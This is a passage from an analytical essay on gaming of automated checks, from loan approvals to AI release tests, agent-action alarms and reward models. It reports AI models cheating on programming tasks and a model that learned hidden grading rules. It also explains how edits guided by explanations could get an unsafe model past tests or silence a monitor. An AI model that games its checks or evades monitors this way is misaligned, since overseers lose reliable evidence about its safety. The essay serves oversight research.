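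The second comparison favours the new classifier, because the simulated people had the kinds of bias it was designed to account for. Before using it, an institution would have to estimate the biases of its own applicants. Lv and colleagues did not test the method on real people who were trying to influence a classifier.

The assumption of perfect rationality may describe operators better than applicants. If people respond perfectly to a cut-off, many cases should land just above it and few just below. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that American credit scores from 2003 show no such pattern at 620, a common cut-off for cheaper loans. Scores on high school exit exams in New York did show it at the pass marks, because teachers, who knew the exact cut-off and controlled the marks, adjusted the scores of students who had narrowly failed. Loan officers who can run repeated trials are in a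 similar position, so a bank that assumes they will make mistakes could easily underestimate them.

### Changing what operators can do

The New York exams also provide evidence that an institution can stop this kind of gaming. Jagadeesan and colleagues, citing earlier research by Dee and others, report that the jumps disappeared after reforms to the grading procedures in 2012 left teachers little opportunity to adjust scores. The pass marks were still public, and the students still had the same reason to want a pass.

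A bank can't always take data entry away from the people who deal with customers, but it can have someone with different incentives review the result. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) examined this arrangement using 76,372 mortgage applications to a major European bank from 2008 to 2011. The bank paid its loan officers for volume. It paid its risk managers a fixed salary and held them responsible if too many borrowers defaulted.

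The bank used a computer rating and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home to select riskier applications, and risk managers reviewed only those. In May 2009, the bank extended the reviews to more applications. Default rates then dropped sharply in the newly reviewed groups, but not in the others. After adjusting for differences between loans and borrowers, Berg estimated that the reviews reduced the odds of default by about 60%.

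A comparison around the new threshold gave a similar result. Among loans for 90% to 100% of a home's value, those rated 5 did not need a review, and 4.36% of them defaulted within two years. Loans with the riskier rating of 6 did need a review, but only 2.54% defaulted.

Officers could have distorted this comparison by changing the inputs of bad applications to avoid a review. The bank had logged their entries, so Berg could repeat the analysis using the rating from each application's first trial. The estimated effect of a review fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, so most of the benefit did not come from officers moving bad loans across the threshold.

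This is strong evidence that a second person with opposing incentives can improve outcomes. It is weaker evidence about gaming, because the study measured defaults, not whether officers falsified fewer entries. In one example, a risk manager refused a loan for an old house because nobody had budgeted for repairs, which could have happened even if every figure on the form was correct.

The reviews also kept some good borrowers from getting a loan. Risk managers refused about a fifth of the applications they saw. By Berg's rough formula, the applicants they refused would have defaulted at twice the average rate. With an average of 5%, that means 10% would have defaulted within two years and 90% would not. (The paper prints 15% instead of 10%, which does not follow from its formula.) The refusals could still make financial sense for the bank, since it earned only about one percentage point a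 year on each loan.

An officer who works with the same reviewer for years can learn what the reviewer overlooks, as experienced officers apparently did at the bank that Brown and colleagues studied. The mortgage bank assigned each risk manager to particular branches, so its officers had the same chance to learn. The bank could have rotated its risk managers, although Berg did not test this. He cites research in which rotating loan officers helped, because officers were reluctant to report bad news about borrowers they had handled themselves.

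Another option is to pay operators according to outcomes, for example by withholding part of a bonus until borrowers have repaid. Cole, Kanz and Klapper, cited by Berg, found that strong incentives made loan officers screen applicants more carefully. The effect was weaker when the pay came later or when officers did not share in the losses. The delay is a problem for lenders because defaults can take years to appear. Paying for outcomes is even harder in foster care, where people may not agree on which outcome to reward. The state could instead stop using the same answers to set both the payment and the child's treatment, so that a dispute about money would no longer distort her care.

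Logs make it easier to decide which cases to check. At the bank where officers ran repeated trials, only about 5,600 applications, or 2.3% of the total, failed at first and passed later. The bank could have limited extra checks to those applications, asking for documents for every debt and cost that an officer had lowered. Its existing document checks did not prevent gaming, partly because a debt that an officer leaves out has no document in the file to check.

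Officers would adapt once they knew about the log. An officer who had learned the cut-off from explanations could enter a false figure on the first trial, and the log would contain nothing unusual. The bank would therefore still need random checks that compare the form with outside records. These checks are more likely to reach a dishonest officer than a dishonest customer, because an officer handles many applications. If the bank checks 2% of applications, a customer who lies once has a 2% chance of being checked, while an officer who falsifies 100 applications a year has an 87% chance of having at least one of them checked.

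## Can counterfactual explanations of language models be trusted?

A loan form has a fixed set of fields, so a program can change one, leave the others alone and measure the size of the change. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, read ordinary text, where one edit can change several things at once. Suppose a bank uses one to assess the letters people send with their loan applications. The model recommends refusing an applicant who wrote that she had been "between jobs since March", but would have recommended approval if she had written "working freelance since March". The edit, which may make the letter false, changes her stated employment and also makes the letter sound more confident. The counterfactual explanation doesn't show which of these two changes altered the model's recommendation.

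It is also hard to tell which edit is the smallest. The number of changed words doesn't reliably show how much the meaning changed, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a good paraphrase can keep it while changing every word. Researchers therefore use several measures, such as the number of changed characters or the estimated similarity in meaning between the two texts. They also can't try every edit. With 10,000 possible replacements for each word, a 100-word letter has about a million one-word edits and about 500 billion two-word edits, and testing each one requires another run of the model.

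*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same text on different runs, so a single test may not show whether an edit works. If the bank's model approves the original letter in 30% of runs, about 30% of useless edits will seem to work when someone tests each one once.

### Searching, rewriting and asking

The closest equivalent to the search on a loan form is a program that replaces words until the answer changes, such as swapping "terrible" for "great" in a film review. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) applies this idea to prompts, the instructions that a user gives a model. A separate classifier scores the model's output for a trait such as toxicity or political bias, and the program looks for changes to the prompt that would have changed the score. This takes a lot of computation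 for long prompts, since the model has to produce new text for every attempt. The program may also find no explanation if the behaviour is the model's default.

Researchers can instead have a second language model rewrite the text, for example to make a letter sound more confident. The result usually reads naturally, but it may not change the first model's answer, so they still have to check whether it does. The second model may also change more than they asked for.

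The easiest way to get a counterfactual explanation is to ask the model what would have changed its answer, and this is the method ordinary users are most likely to use. The reply is in effect a prediction of how the model would respond to a different text, and it can be wrong.

### How well models predict their own answers

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested language models' counterfactual explanations of their own predictions. They used tabular data written out as text, so that they could measure the distance between inputs. Each prompt described a person, a house or a patient with two to four features, and the model predicted whether the person earned over $50,000, the house cost over $1.5 million or the patient had heart disease. The researchers ran each model on every combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per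 task, so they knew exactly where its answer changed.

They then asked the model to revise each description so that its answer would be the opposite, and looked up its actual answer to the revised version. In one condition they accepted any revision, and in the other they asked for the smallest one that would work and explained how to measure the size of a revision. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, the most capable of the seven models. "Overshoot" is how much further a successful revision went than necessary, as a share of the greatest possible distance in the dataset.

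| Task | Any revision: answer changed | Any revision: overshoot | Smallest revision: answer changed | Smallest revision: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 16% | 50% | 2% |
| House prices | 100% | 42% | 40% | 1% |
| Heart disease | 100% | 50% | 32% | 2% |

When o3 was free to make any revision, it always succeeded but usually went much too far. In 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive enough, it returned the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. A homeowner who read this would learn almost nothing about how small a change would have been enough. When the researchers asked for the smallest revision, the successful ones were close to ideal, but on every task at least half failed. Averaged over all seven models, only 36% worked for income, 20% for house prices and 27% for heart disease.

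Unstable answers do not explain the failures. When the researchers checked Llama 3.3 70B's failed revisions on the income task against 50 rewordings of the question, 91% failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures either, at least for o3, which compared distances correctly in all 1,000 test questions. The researchers also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts, in which the model often treated the classifier as an external system and never considered that it would judge the revision itself. Telling the model to predict its own answers step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

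These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the test for smallest revisions on newer models.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven openly available models on a wider range of tasks. Depending on the model, between 42% and 99% of the revised film reviews produced the intended answer, compared with at most 13% of the revised school maths problems. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered that a parcel weighed 16 pounds, and the researchers asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed one weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26.

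The test has to take place in a new conversation. When the earlier exchange was still in the context, the models gave the intended answer to between 17% and 86% of the revised maths problems, because that exchange showed which answer the researchers wanted. An overseer who checks an explanation by asking a follow-up question in the same chat could easily get a false confirmation.

A later study suggests that larger models are better at writing edits that change their own answers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from two families on film reviews and on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest models succeeded in 4% to 51% of cases, and the largest in 87% to 94%. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in size. However, replacing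 "dull" with "engaging" in a review would probably change the answer of almost any competent model, so we learn little about a particular model from its success on this task. Kalyvas and colleagues also could not know the nearest edit that would have worked, so they measured only how close the edits stayed to the original text.

Researchers found that explanations can look better without being more accurate. When they asked a model to name the words behind its answer before making its edits, the edits became smaller and fell more often on passages that people had marked as important. But the edits did not consistently become better at changing the answer. Someone who judges explanations by how sensible they look might therefore choose the wrong one.

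### Predicting the model's answers to other questions

An explanation can be useful even if it misses the exact point where an answer changes. If a model explains a diagnosis mainly by the patient's age, a doctor can guess how the diagnosis might differ for an older or younger patient. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turned this idea into a test called counterfactual simulatability, in which a person reads a model's answer and explanation, then predicts its answers to related questions. The test measures how many other questions the explanation covers and how often the predictions are right. The explanations are usually ordinary prose, and "counterfactual" refers to the altered questions.

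Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied a version of the test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as health and income. Five other AI models predicted each model's answer to the second case, first without and then with its explanation of the first. If A is the share of correct predictions, the normalized gain is

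$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

so a rise from 70% to 80% correct is a gain of one third. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one by a different model that had given the same answer, by about 2 to 4 percentage points. This is evidence that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. It is compatible with the failures described above, because naming an important feature is easier than finding the value at which the answer changes.

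Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A person who believed the first explanation would have expected the car to continue.

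People seem to benefit much less from explanations than AI predictors do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61% to 63%, a difference of about 15 correct predictions in 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. In the same study, a weaker AI judge improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15.

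Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people, but the improvement is small and could be due to chance. The increase in confidence is more worrying for oversight. Their AI judge agreed with the human participants' predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for two people guessing at random. Results from AI predictors, including those of Mayne and colleagues, therefore may not apply to human readers.

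### What reward models reward

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new answers. The chatbot learns to write answers that score well. Here the outcome is how good the answer really is.

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) studied three small reward models. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o rewrote the preferred answer to be worse and the rejected one to be better along 15 attributes, such as correctness, assertiveness and length. A contrastive explanation consists of both the edits that reversed the reward model's preference and those that didn't.

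One reward model correctly preferred an answer that declined to help with betting on dog fights, but its reward for that answer went up when GPT-4o made the text disrespectful or added incorrect information. Jiang and colleagues found that two larger models also gave higher rewards after disrespectful edits. In another example, two reward models both preferred an answer that protected someone's private details. The first reversed its preference when the answer became less assertive, while the second did not. Comparing only the original answers would have suggested that the two models judged answers by the same criteria.

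Such explanations depend on the quality of the rewriting, since an edit meant to change the tone may also change the content. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested explanations in both directions. If a reward model favours assertive wording, adding it to the lower-scoring answer should raise the reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower it. When GPT-4o picked explanations from the 15 attributes of Jiang and colleagues, only 19% to 23% passed both tests. When it wrote its own, 35% to 38% passed. He and colleagues then trained a model on the results of such tests, and 38% to 48% of its explanations passed. Even then, more than half failed at least one test, though clumsy rewriting may account for some of the failures.

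They used this trained model to identify six habits that the reward model RM-Mistral-7B seemed to reward without good reason, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details and assertive wording. In their illustration, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes more assertive when "should" replaces "can". Another version adds a claim of 80% to 90% confidence that nothing in the question supports.

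The researchers also used the six habits to repair reward models. They added each habit to poor answers and trained the models to keep preferring the good ones. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a test of resistance to gaming rose from 70% to 79%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76%, so most of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

Reward models also respond to the user's opinion. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions where they had preferred the correct answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to preferring it in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

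Some surface properties are relevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that rewards rise with length when the extra words add information, and that the relation levels off beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Length is therefore partly an effect feature, meaning that thoroughness tends to make an answer longer but padding doesn't make it thorough. The paper also cites a case in which training a chatbot to exploit either length or flattery increased the other, so removing one bias at a time may not be enough.

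### Acting on a true rule or a false one

If a reward model favours assertive wording, an accurate explanation of it shows people that they can raise the score by sounding more certain. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues warn that users could exploit language models' counterfactual explanations in this way, and they want developers to be able to detect such exploitation before offering the explanations.

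People who rely on an inaccurate explanation learn a rule that the model doesn't follow. If someone acted on o3's smallest revisions for 100 heart patients, the verdict would stay the same for about 68 of them. A loan applicant might make her letter more formal for a model that ignores formality, and she would be no more likely to get the loan or to repay it. An overseer who believed the same rule might look for problems in the wrong letters.

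A wrong explanation can also help by accident. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* gives the example of a model that tells a clinician it would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if the patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. Treating high blood pressure can help the patient even if lowering it doesn't change the model's prediction.

An overseer can catch many false rules by running the edited text several times in new conversations. But an edit passes this check if it reliably changes the verdict, even if it does so by gaming the model. To tell gaming from improvement, she also has to judge the edited text, or the case it describes, without relying on the model's score.

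## Does the risk carry over to people who oversee capable AI systems?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who oversee AI systems game their checks when shown counterfactual explanations. The available evidence is indirect. It comes from comparing the overseers' situation with that of the loan officers and caseworkers who changed their inputs, and from what AI developers have done when a test result mattered to them.

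### Three verdicts an overseer can influence

Before a company releases a new model, it may require the model to pass a test, such as one that checks whether it refuses to help build weapons. The outcome is how the model will behave once people use it, and the score is its test result. The overseer is the employee who runs the test and can delay the release. She may also choose which version of the model is tested, how long it can work on each question, and which of several runs counts.

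Other checks run while a system is in use, such as the monitor described earlier, a classifier that raises alarms about the actions of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself). The outcome here is whether the action does harm. The overseer who handles the alarms often writes the agent's instructions and decides what goes into its log. She may also write part of the classifier's input. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a classifier whose input includes a policy written by its user, so rewording the policy can change a verdict. One version was right in 89.5% of cases on one test and 76.8% on another. With that many errors, an overseer will often have an honest reason to reword the policy, which makes a dishonest rewording hard to recognize.

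Developers also use reward models and chatbot judges to score answers, so they can choose training data or pick the best of several answers. The score is a proxy for an answer's actual quality. The person responsible for quality decides which answers are compared, how they are formatted and, if the judge is a chatbot, what grading instructions it gets.

| Setting | Outcome | Score | Inputs the overseer may control |
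|---|---|---|---|
| Release test | How the model behaves in use | Test result | Version, settings, choice of run, sometimes training data |
| Alarm on an agent's actions | Whether an action does harm | Danger score | Agent's instructions, contents of the log, written policy |
| Reward model or AI judge | How good an answer is | Reward or grade | Candidate answers, format, grading instructions |

### Four conditions for gaming

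Gaming is most likely when four conditions hold. First, the score depends on effect features, so someone can change the score without changing the outcome. Second, the inputs are easy to change. Third, the overseer gains from a pass. Fourth, she sees the true outcome late or never, so she neither learns from a mistake nor faces the consequences. All four held for the European bank's loan officers, who kept entering new figures until an application passed. The judgements in the next table are based on how such checks usually work, because nobody has measured them.

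| Condition | Release test | Alarm on an agent's actions | Reward model or AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score rests on effect features | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Inputs are cheap to change | Some of them | Yes | Yes |
| Overseer gains from a pass | Yes, if the developer employs her | Depends on how her employer judges her | Weakly |
| True outcome appears late or never | Yes, for rare harms | Often | Less often |

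A model's test answers result from what it can do and how it tends to behave. If it has memorized the answers, it scores well without having changed in any other way. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares this with the diesel cars that Volkswagen programmed to recognize a laboratory test and emit less during it. The cars met the test's stated criterion, low emissions in the laboratory, but defeated its purpose, which was to find out how much they emitted on the road.

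Submitting a different version of a model takes little effort, while retraining it can be very expensive. Even so, Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, notes that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests. The company can start selling once its model passes, and a rare but serious harm may take months to appear. An outside evaluator has less to gain from a pass, unless she depends on the company for her next contract.

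Alarms are a more mixed case. If a classifier reacts to a command that deletes customers' files, removing the command prevents the harm, but removing a telltale phrase, as in the earlier example, only stops the alarm. The explanation has the same form in both cases: the action would not have set off the alarm without this piece of text. (Training an agent against such a classifier carries a similar risk, because the agent may learn to avoid alarms without behaving better.) The overseer's motive depends on how her employer measures her work. An employer who counts open alarms gives her a reason to make them stop, while one who plants known bad actions in the log and counts how many she catches gives her a reason to keep the classifier sensitive.

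An explanation of an alarm also depends on the cut-off. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) combines a classifier for unsafe conversations with a method for finding the turns and words behind each flag. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.445 while choosing between designs and 0.645 in the final test. They reported separately how often an edit reversed the verdict, because that rate depends on the cut-off. An edit too small to stop an alarm at 0.445 may be enough at 0.645, so an overseer who can also change the cut-off could stop the same alarm by editing the conversation or by raising the cut-off.

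With reward models, the overseer has less reason to game. She needs a good chatbot, and a high reward does her little good if the chatbot does badly in other tests or annoys its users. The training procedure also does most of the searching for high-reward answers without her. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that models trained on an AI judge's feedback may learn the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a structural similarity between tuning a model for benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and optimizing it against a reward model, though it doesn't claim that the two have a single cause. The danger here is mostly that the overseer will make an honest mistake. If she reads that an answer would have won if it had sounded more certain, she may conclude that certainty is a virtue and add it to the grading instructions.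 Every answer the judge then selects will carry that mistake into training.

### Twenty tries or one explanation

Suppose that a release test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time because its result depends partly on chance. The probability that the model passes at least once in n independent tries is

$$1-0.95^{\,n}$$

If a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that the model passes at least once is 14% over three tries, 40% over ten and 64% over 20. To keep that chance at 5% over 20 tries, the company would need a test that wrongly passes an unsafe model only about 0.26% of the time.

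The tries may not be independent, though. Suppose one unsafe model in ten passes half the time and the other nine never pass. The test still has an average error rate of 5%, but after 20 tries only about 10% of unsafe models have got through. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives a real example in which choosing the best of several versions made no difference. The researchers saved eight versions of a model from a single training run, picked the best one on half of their 100 prompts and scored it on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. The scores on the unused half matched the reported ones in every setting. That can happen if the versions share the same errors, or if the best one really is better.

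After one failure, an overseer who gets an explanation can learn what would have changed the verdict, make that change and pass on the second try, without relying on luck. This can work even for the nine in ten models that would never have passed by chance, as long as some easy edit satisfies the test. Language models' explanations of their own verdicts are often wrong, but a few attempts make up for that. If each suggested edit has an independent one-in-three chance of working, one plain try and three edited ones get an unsafe model through 72% of the time, which is more often than 20 tries without explanations.

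A second test on fresh questions removes most of the benefit of luck. If a model has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries, requiring it to then pass an independent test at the first attempt lowers its chance to about 3%. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) used a similar separation between selection and final evaluation. A version of a robot's control model qualified if it completed at most 10% of the tasks it was supposed to give up and lost at most ten percentage points on the others. The researchers chose among the qualifying versions before looking at the results on tasks they had held back. A fresh test offers less protection against an edit that came from an explanation, because assertive wording that sways one AI judge may well sway the next.

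### How developers have selected and tuned for tests

The best-documented case of repeated tries comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that its organizers let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

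Singh and colleagues tested the effect of this practice by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, as they should for identical copies, so a company that publishes only the higher score gains a few places by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The gain from submitting many versions is less clear, because the paper reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

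They also raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test that closely tracks the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. This is close to gaming as defined here, although Arena voters may simply have wanted the kind of answer the model had learned to give.

Ferrara recounts that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that briefly took second place on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the published results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so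 he may have known this only second-hand.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found models that had apparently trained on the benchmarks used to test them. The researchers gave four openly available models questions from 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same benchmarks, word for word and with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of one set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. When the researchers marked every reproduced example as wrong, the model's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of these problems anyway, but it lowered a comparable DeepSeek model's score by only 1.5 points.

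The paper also discusses Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that works as an agent. In an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, the model stated, in 23% of its attempts, grading rules that existed only in a benchmark's hidden tests, while its predecessor never did. In a repeat of the audit, researchers asked it to list its instructions for a task that called for harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. It listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although the task had not mentioned any.

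Like a counterfactual explanation, a leaked grading rule shows what would turn a fail into a pass. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the rule. It had learned what satisfied the test so well that it no longer did what the user asked.

OpenAI has twice had to give up on a test of programming ability. It created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026 because some of its tests were faulty and models had seen the tasks in training. The test mattered for more than advertising, since OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes tracking such capabilities as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months (Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting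 AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026). In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after engineers found about 30% of the public tasks to be broken. Models did become much better at programming in that period, but it is unclear from the scores alone how much of the rise was due to memorization.

These cases show that some developers make repeated attempts and report results selectively when a score matters, and that test material gets into training data. They are weaker evidence of deliberate gaming, since a developer who collects text from the internet can pick up test questions by accident. None of these developers is known to have used counterfactual explanations. Nearly all of the cases also concern tests on which a high score helps sell the model. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer who wants to release the model would hope for a low score, but leaked answers would make the model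 look more dangerous than it is.

### Raising the reward for a pass

The reward for passing may soon grow. In December 2026, three major proposals before the US Congress would each have set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a release. None of them is law. If approval depended on a test result, failing could block a company's launch instead of lowering its model a few places on a leaderboard.

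*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), an earlier proposal to use standardized scores to decide whether a high-risk system may operate, acknowledges that developers optimize for any test that becomes a legal target. It proposes setting minimums on several separate measures and requiring evidence, such as logs, for each score. Several minimums do make it harder to pass by luck. If a model must pass two independent tests in the same try, and each wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time, an unsafe model has a 0.25% chance of passing in a single try and about a 5% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries. But a developer who has an explanation of each failure could still work on passing the tests one at a time.

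Limits on retries would help against both. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every result permanently and suggest limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail covering leakage checks, hidden requirements and results on any cleaner part of the test. For a release test, the trail should also list the failed attempts and any explanations the developer received. The European bank kept a similar log of its officers' trials but didn't use the log to stop them.

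### The case for explaining checks to overseers

A check that relies on the wrong features is dangerous even if nobody games it, and an overseer who sees only "pass" or "fail" will struggle to notice the problem. A counterfactual explanation could help. For example, some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct programs because a helper function did not have the name used in the reference solution. An engineer who learned that the program would have passed with a different function name would see immediately that the test was faulty and could repair it. She could also just rename the function to get a pass, but because the program was already correct, that would make the score more accurate.

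Outsiders can use such information too. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), Droste, Fitzek and colleagues disclose that they accidentally trained their model on paraphrased questions from GPQA, a science test. GPQA's only set of questions is in a file labelled "train", so their software treated it as training data. The model's score on the hardest part of the test rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, much like its scores on other tests, and the team did not notice the error. Other people found the questions soon after the team published the data. The team then withdrew the results, corrected the dataset and changed how it selects sources. The team had been open about data rather than about a model's verdicts, but the same argument applies, because information that someone could use for gaming allowed others to find a fault that was not apparent from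 the scores.

Supporters of explanations can add that an overseer who cares about the outcome has no reason to game. Developers need accurate tests to choose between versions of their own models, so a spoiled test can leave them with a worse product. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives this as one reason for removing 20,671 samples related to benchmark questions from the models' later training data. In *IndustryLLM* (2026), the developers had used a model's errors on a procurement benchmark to decide what to train it on next, so they no longer present the benchmark as a blind test. Gaming can also harm the people who do it. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved in the Llama 4 results and sidelined the whole department.

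Even flawed tests can be useful. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote several of the papers on strategic classification discussed earlier, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes his research into where benchmarks went wrong and why they have driven progress anyway. The field would not have advanced as it has if developers' tuning had only raised scores.

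This argument is persuasive for people who build a model for their own use and will suffer if it is bad. It is weaker for a company that needs a certificate, because the company benefits from passing and other people may bear the harm. An overseer who cares about the outcome may also game the inputs in good faith, because she may believe that the phrase she deletes caused the bad conduct.

Overseers who receive explanations may still miss the faults. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that, according to the great majority of research, people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. He proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they present evidence that the form of oversight works and then get public approval. His conclusion concerns people who review one decision at a time. An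 auditor who can spend weeks on a single check, with hundreds of explanations, has a better chance of finding faults. Green's demand for evidence still applies to her, but a company could meet it fairly easily by planting known faults in a check and counting how many its auditors find with and without explanations.

The risk depends largely on what the reader of an explanation can change. A reader who can rewrite the test but not the model's entry can use the explanation to repair the test or, at worst, to loosen it. If she can change only the entry, she can send the explanation to someone who repairs tests or use it to change the entry so that the model passes, but only changing the entry helps her meet a deadline.

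### Where the comparison with loans fails

Berg and colleagues recognized gaming at the European bank by comparing default rates across many loans. An AI company releases only a few models a year, and each differs from the last, so nobody can calculate whether models that passed on the twentieth try later caused harm more often than those that passed on the first. Wrongly passing one model also matters far more than wrongly approving one loan, since it can affect everyone who uses the model.

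On the other hand, an overseer can run the same AI model on thousands of new cases before anyone depends on it, which a bank can't do with a borrower. MaxxBench, a benchmark that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also uses, makes small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks but 62.5% of the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may be somewhat harder, so tuning may not explain all of the drop. But the comparison takes days, while a bank waits years to see which borrowers default. Whether the fourth condition, a late or invisible outcome, applies therefore depends partly on how much testing the overseer does.

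A borrower also can't make the bank's scoring worse. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) contrasts an AI agent that puts its effort into whatever a fixed check measures with one capable enough to produce work that the check can't assess accurately. Overseers can respond to the first by measuring more. With the second, the check covers less as the agent improves, and better checks might never catch up. The paper conjectures this but doesn't prove it. If it is right, explanations would become less useful for repair at the same time, because they would describe a check that tracks the outcome less and less accurately.

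Perhaps the most important difference is that no human has to read the explanation. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes development systems that use test results to decide which model versions and proposed changes to keep, including in training that runs autonomously. An agent in such a system could read why a version had failed, edit it and run the test again. If each try took a minute, it could make hundreds overnight.

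Human weaknesses have limited gaming in most of the evidence so far. Participants in experiments misjudged which features counted, and most rejected loan applications never passed. An agent told only to raise the score might have none of these limits. It also has no customer in front of it and no career to lose, so fear of being caught may not restrain it as it does some loan officers.

Whether agents would use explanations this way probably varies from model to model. According to Frischholz in *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the evaluation organization METR reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to cheat on programming tasks to an extent not seen before. Cawley (2026) writes in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that by December the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A more honest agent might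 refuse to delete a telltale phrase just to stop an alarm, or might point out that the test is faulty. But it could also game the test in good faith, as people do, if nobody has told it which features cause the outcome.

A company can record every edit an agent makes and every explanation it reads, which is more than the bank's log contained. The human overseer would then have to work out which edits changed the system's behaviour and which changed only what the test measures. She would need cases the agent has never seen, because it will already have made the score look good on the others.
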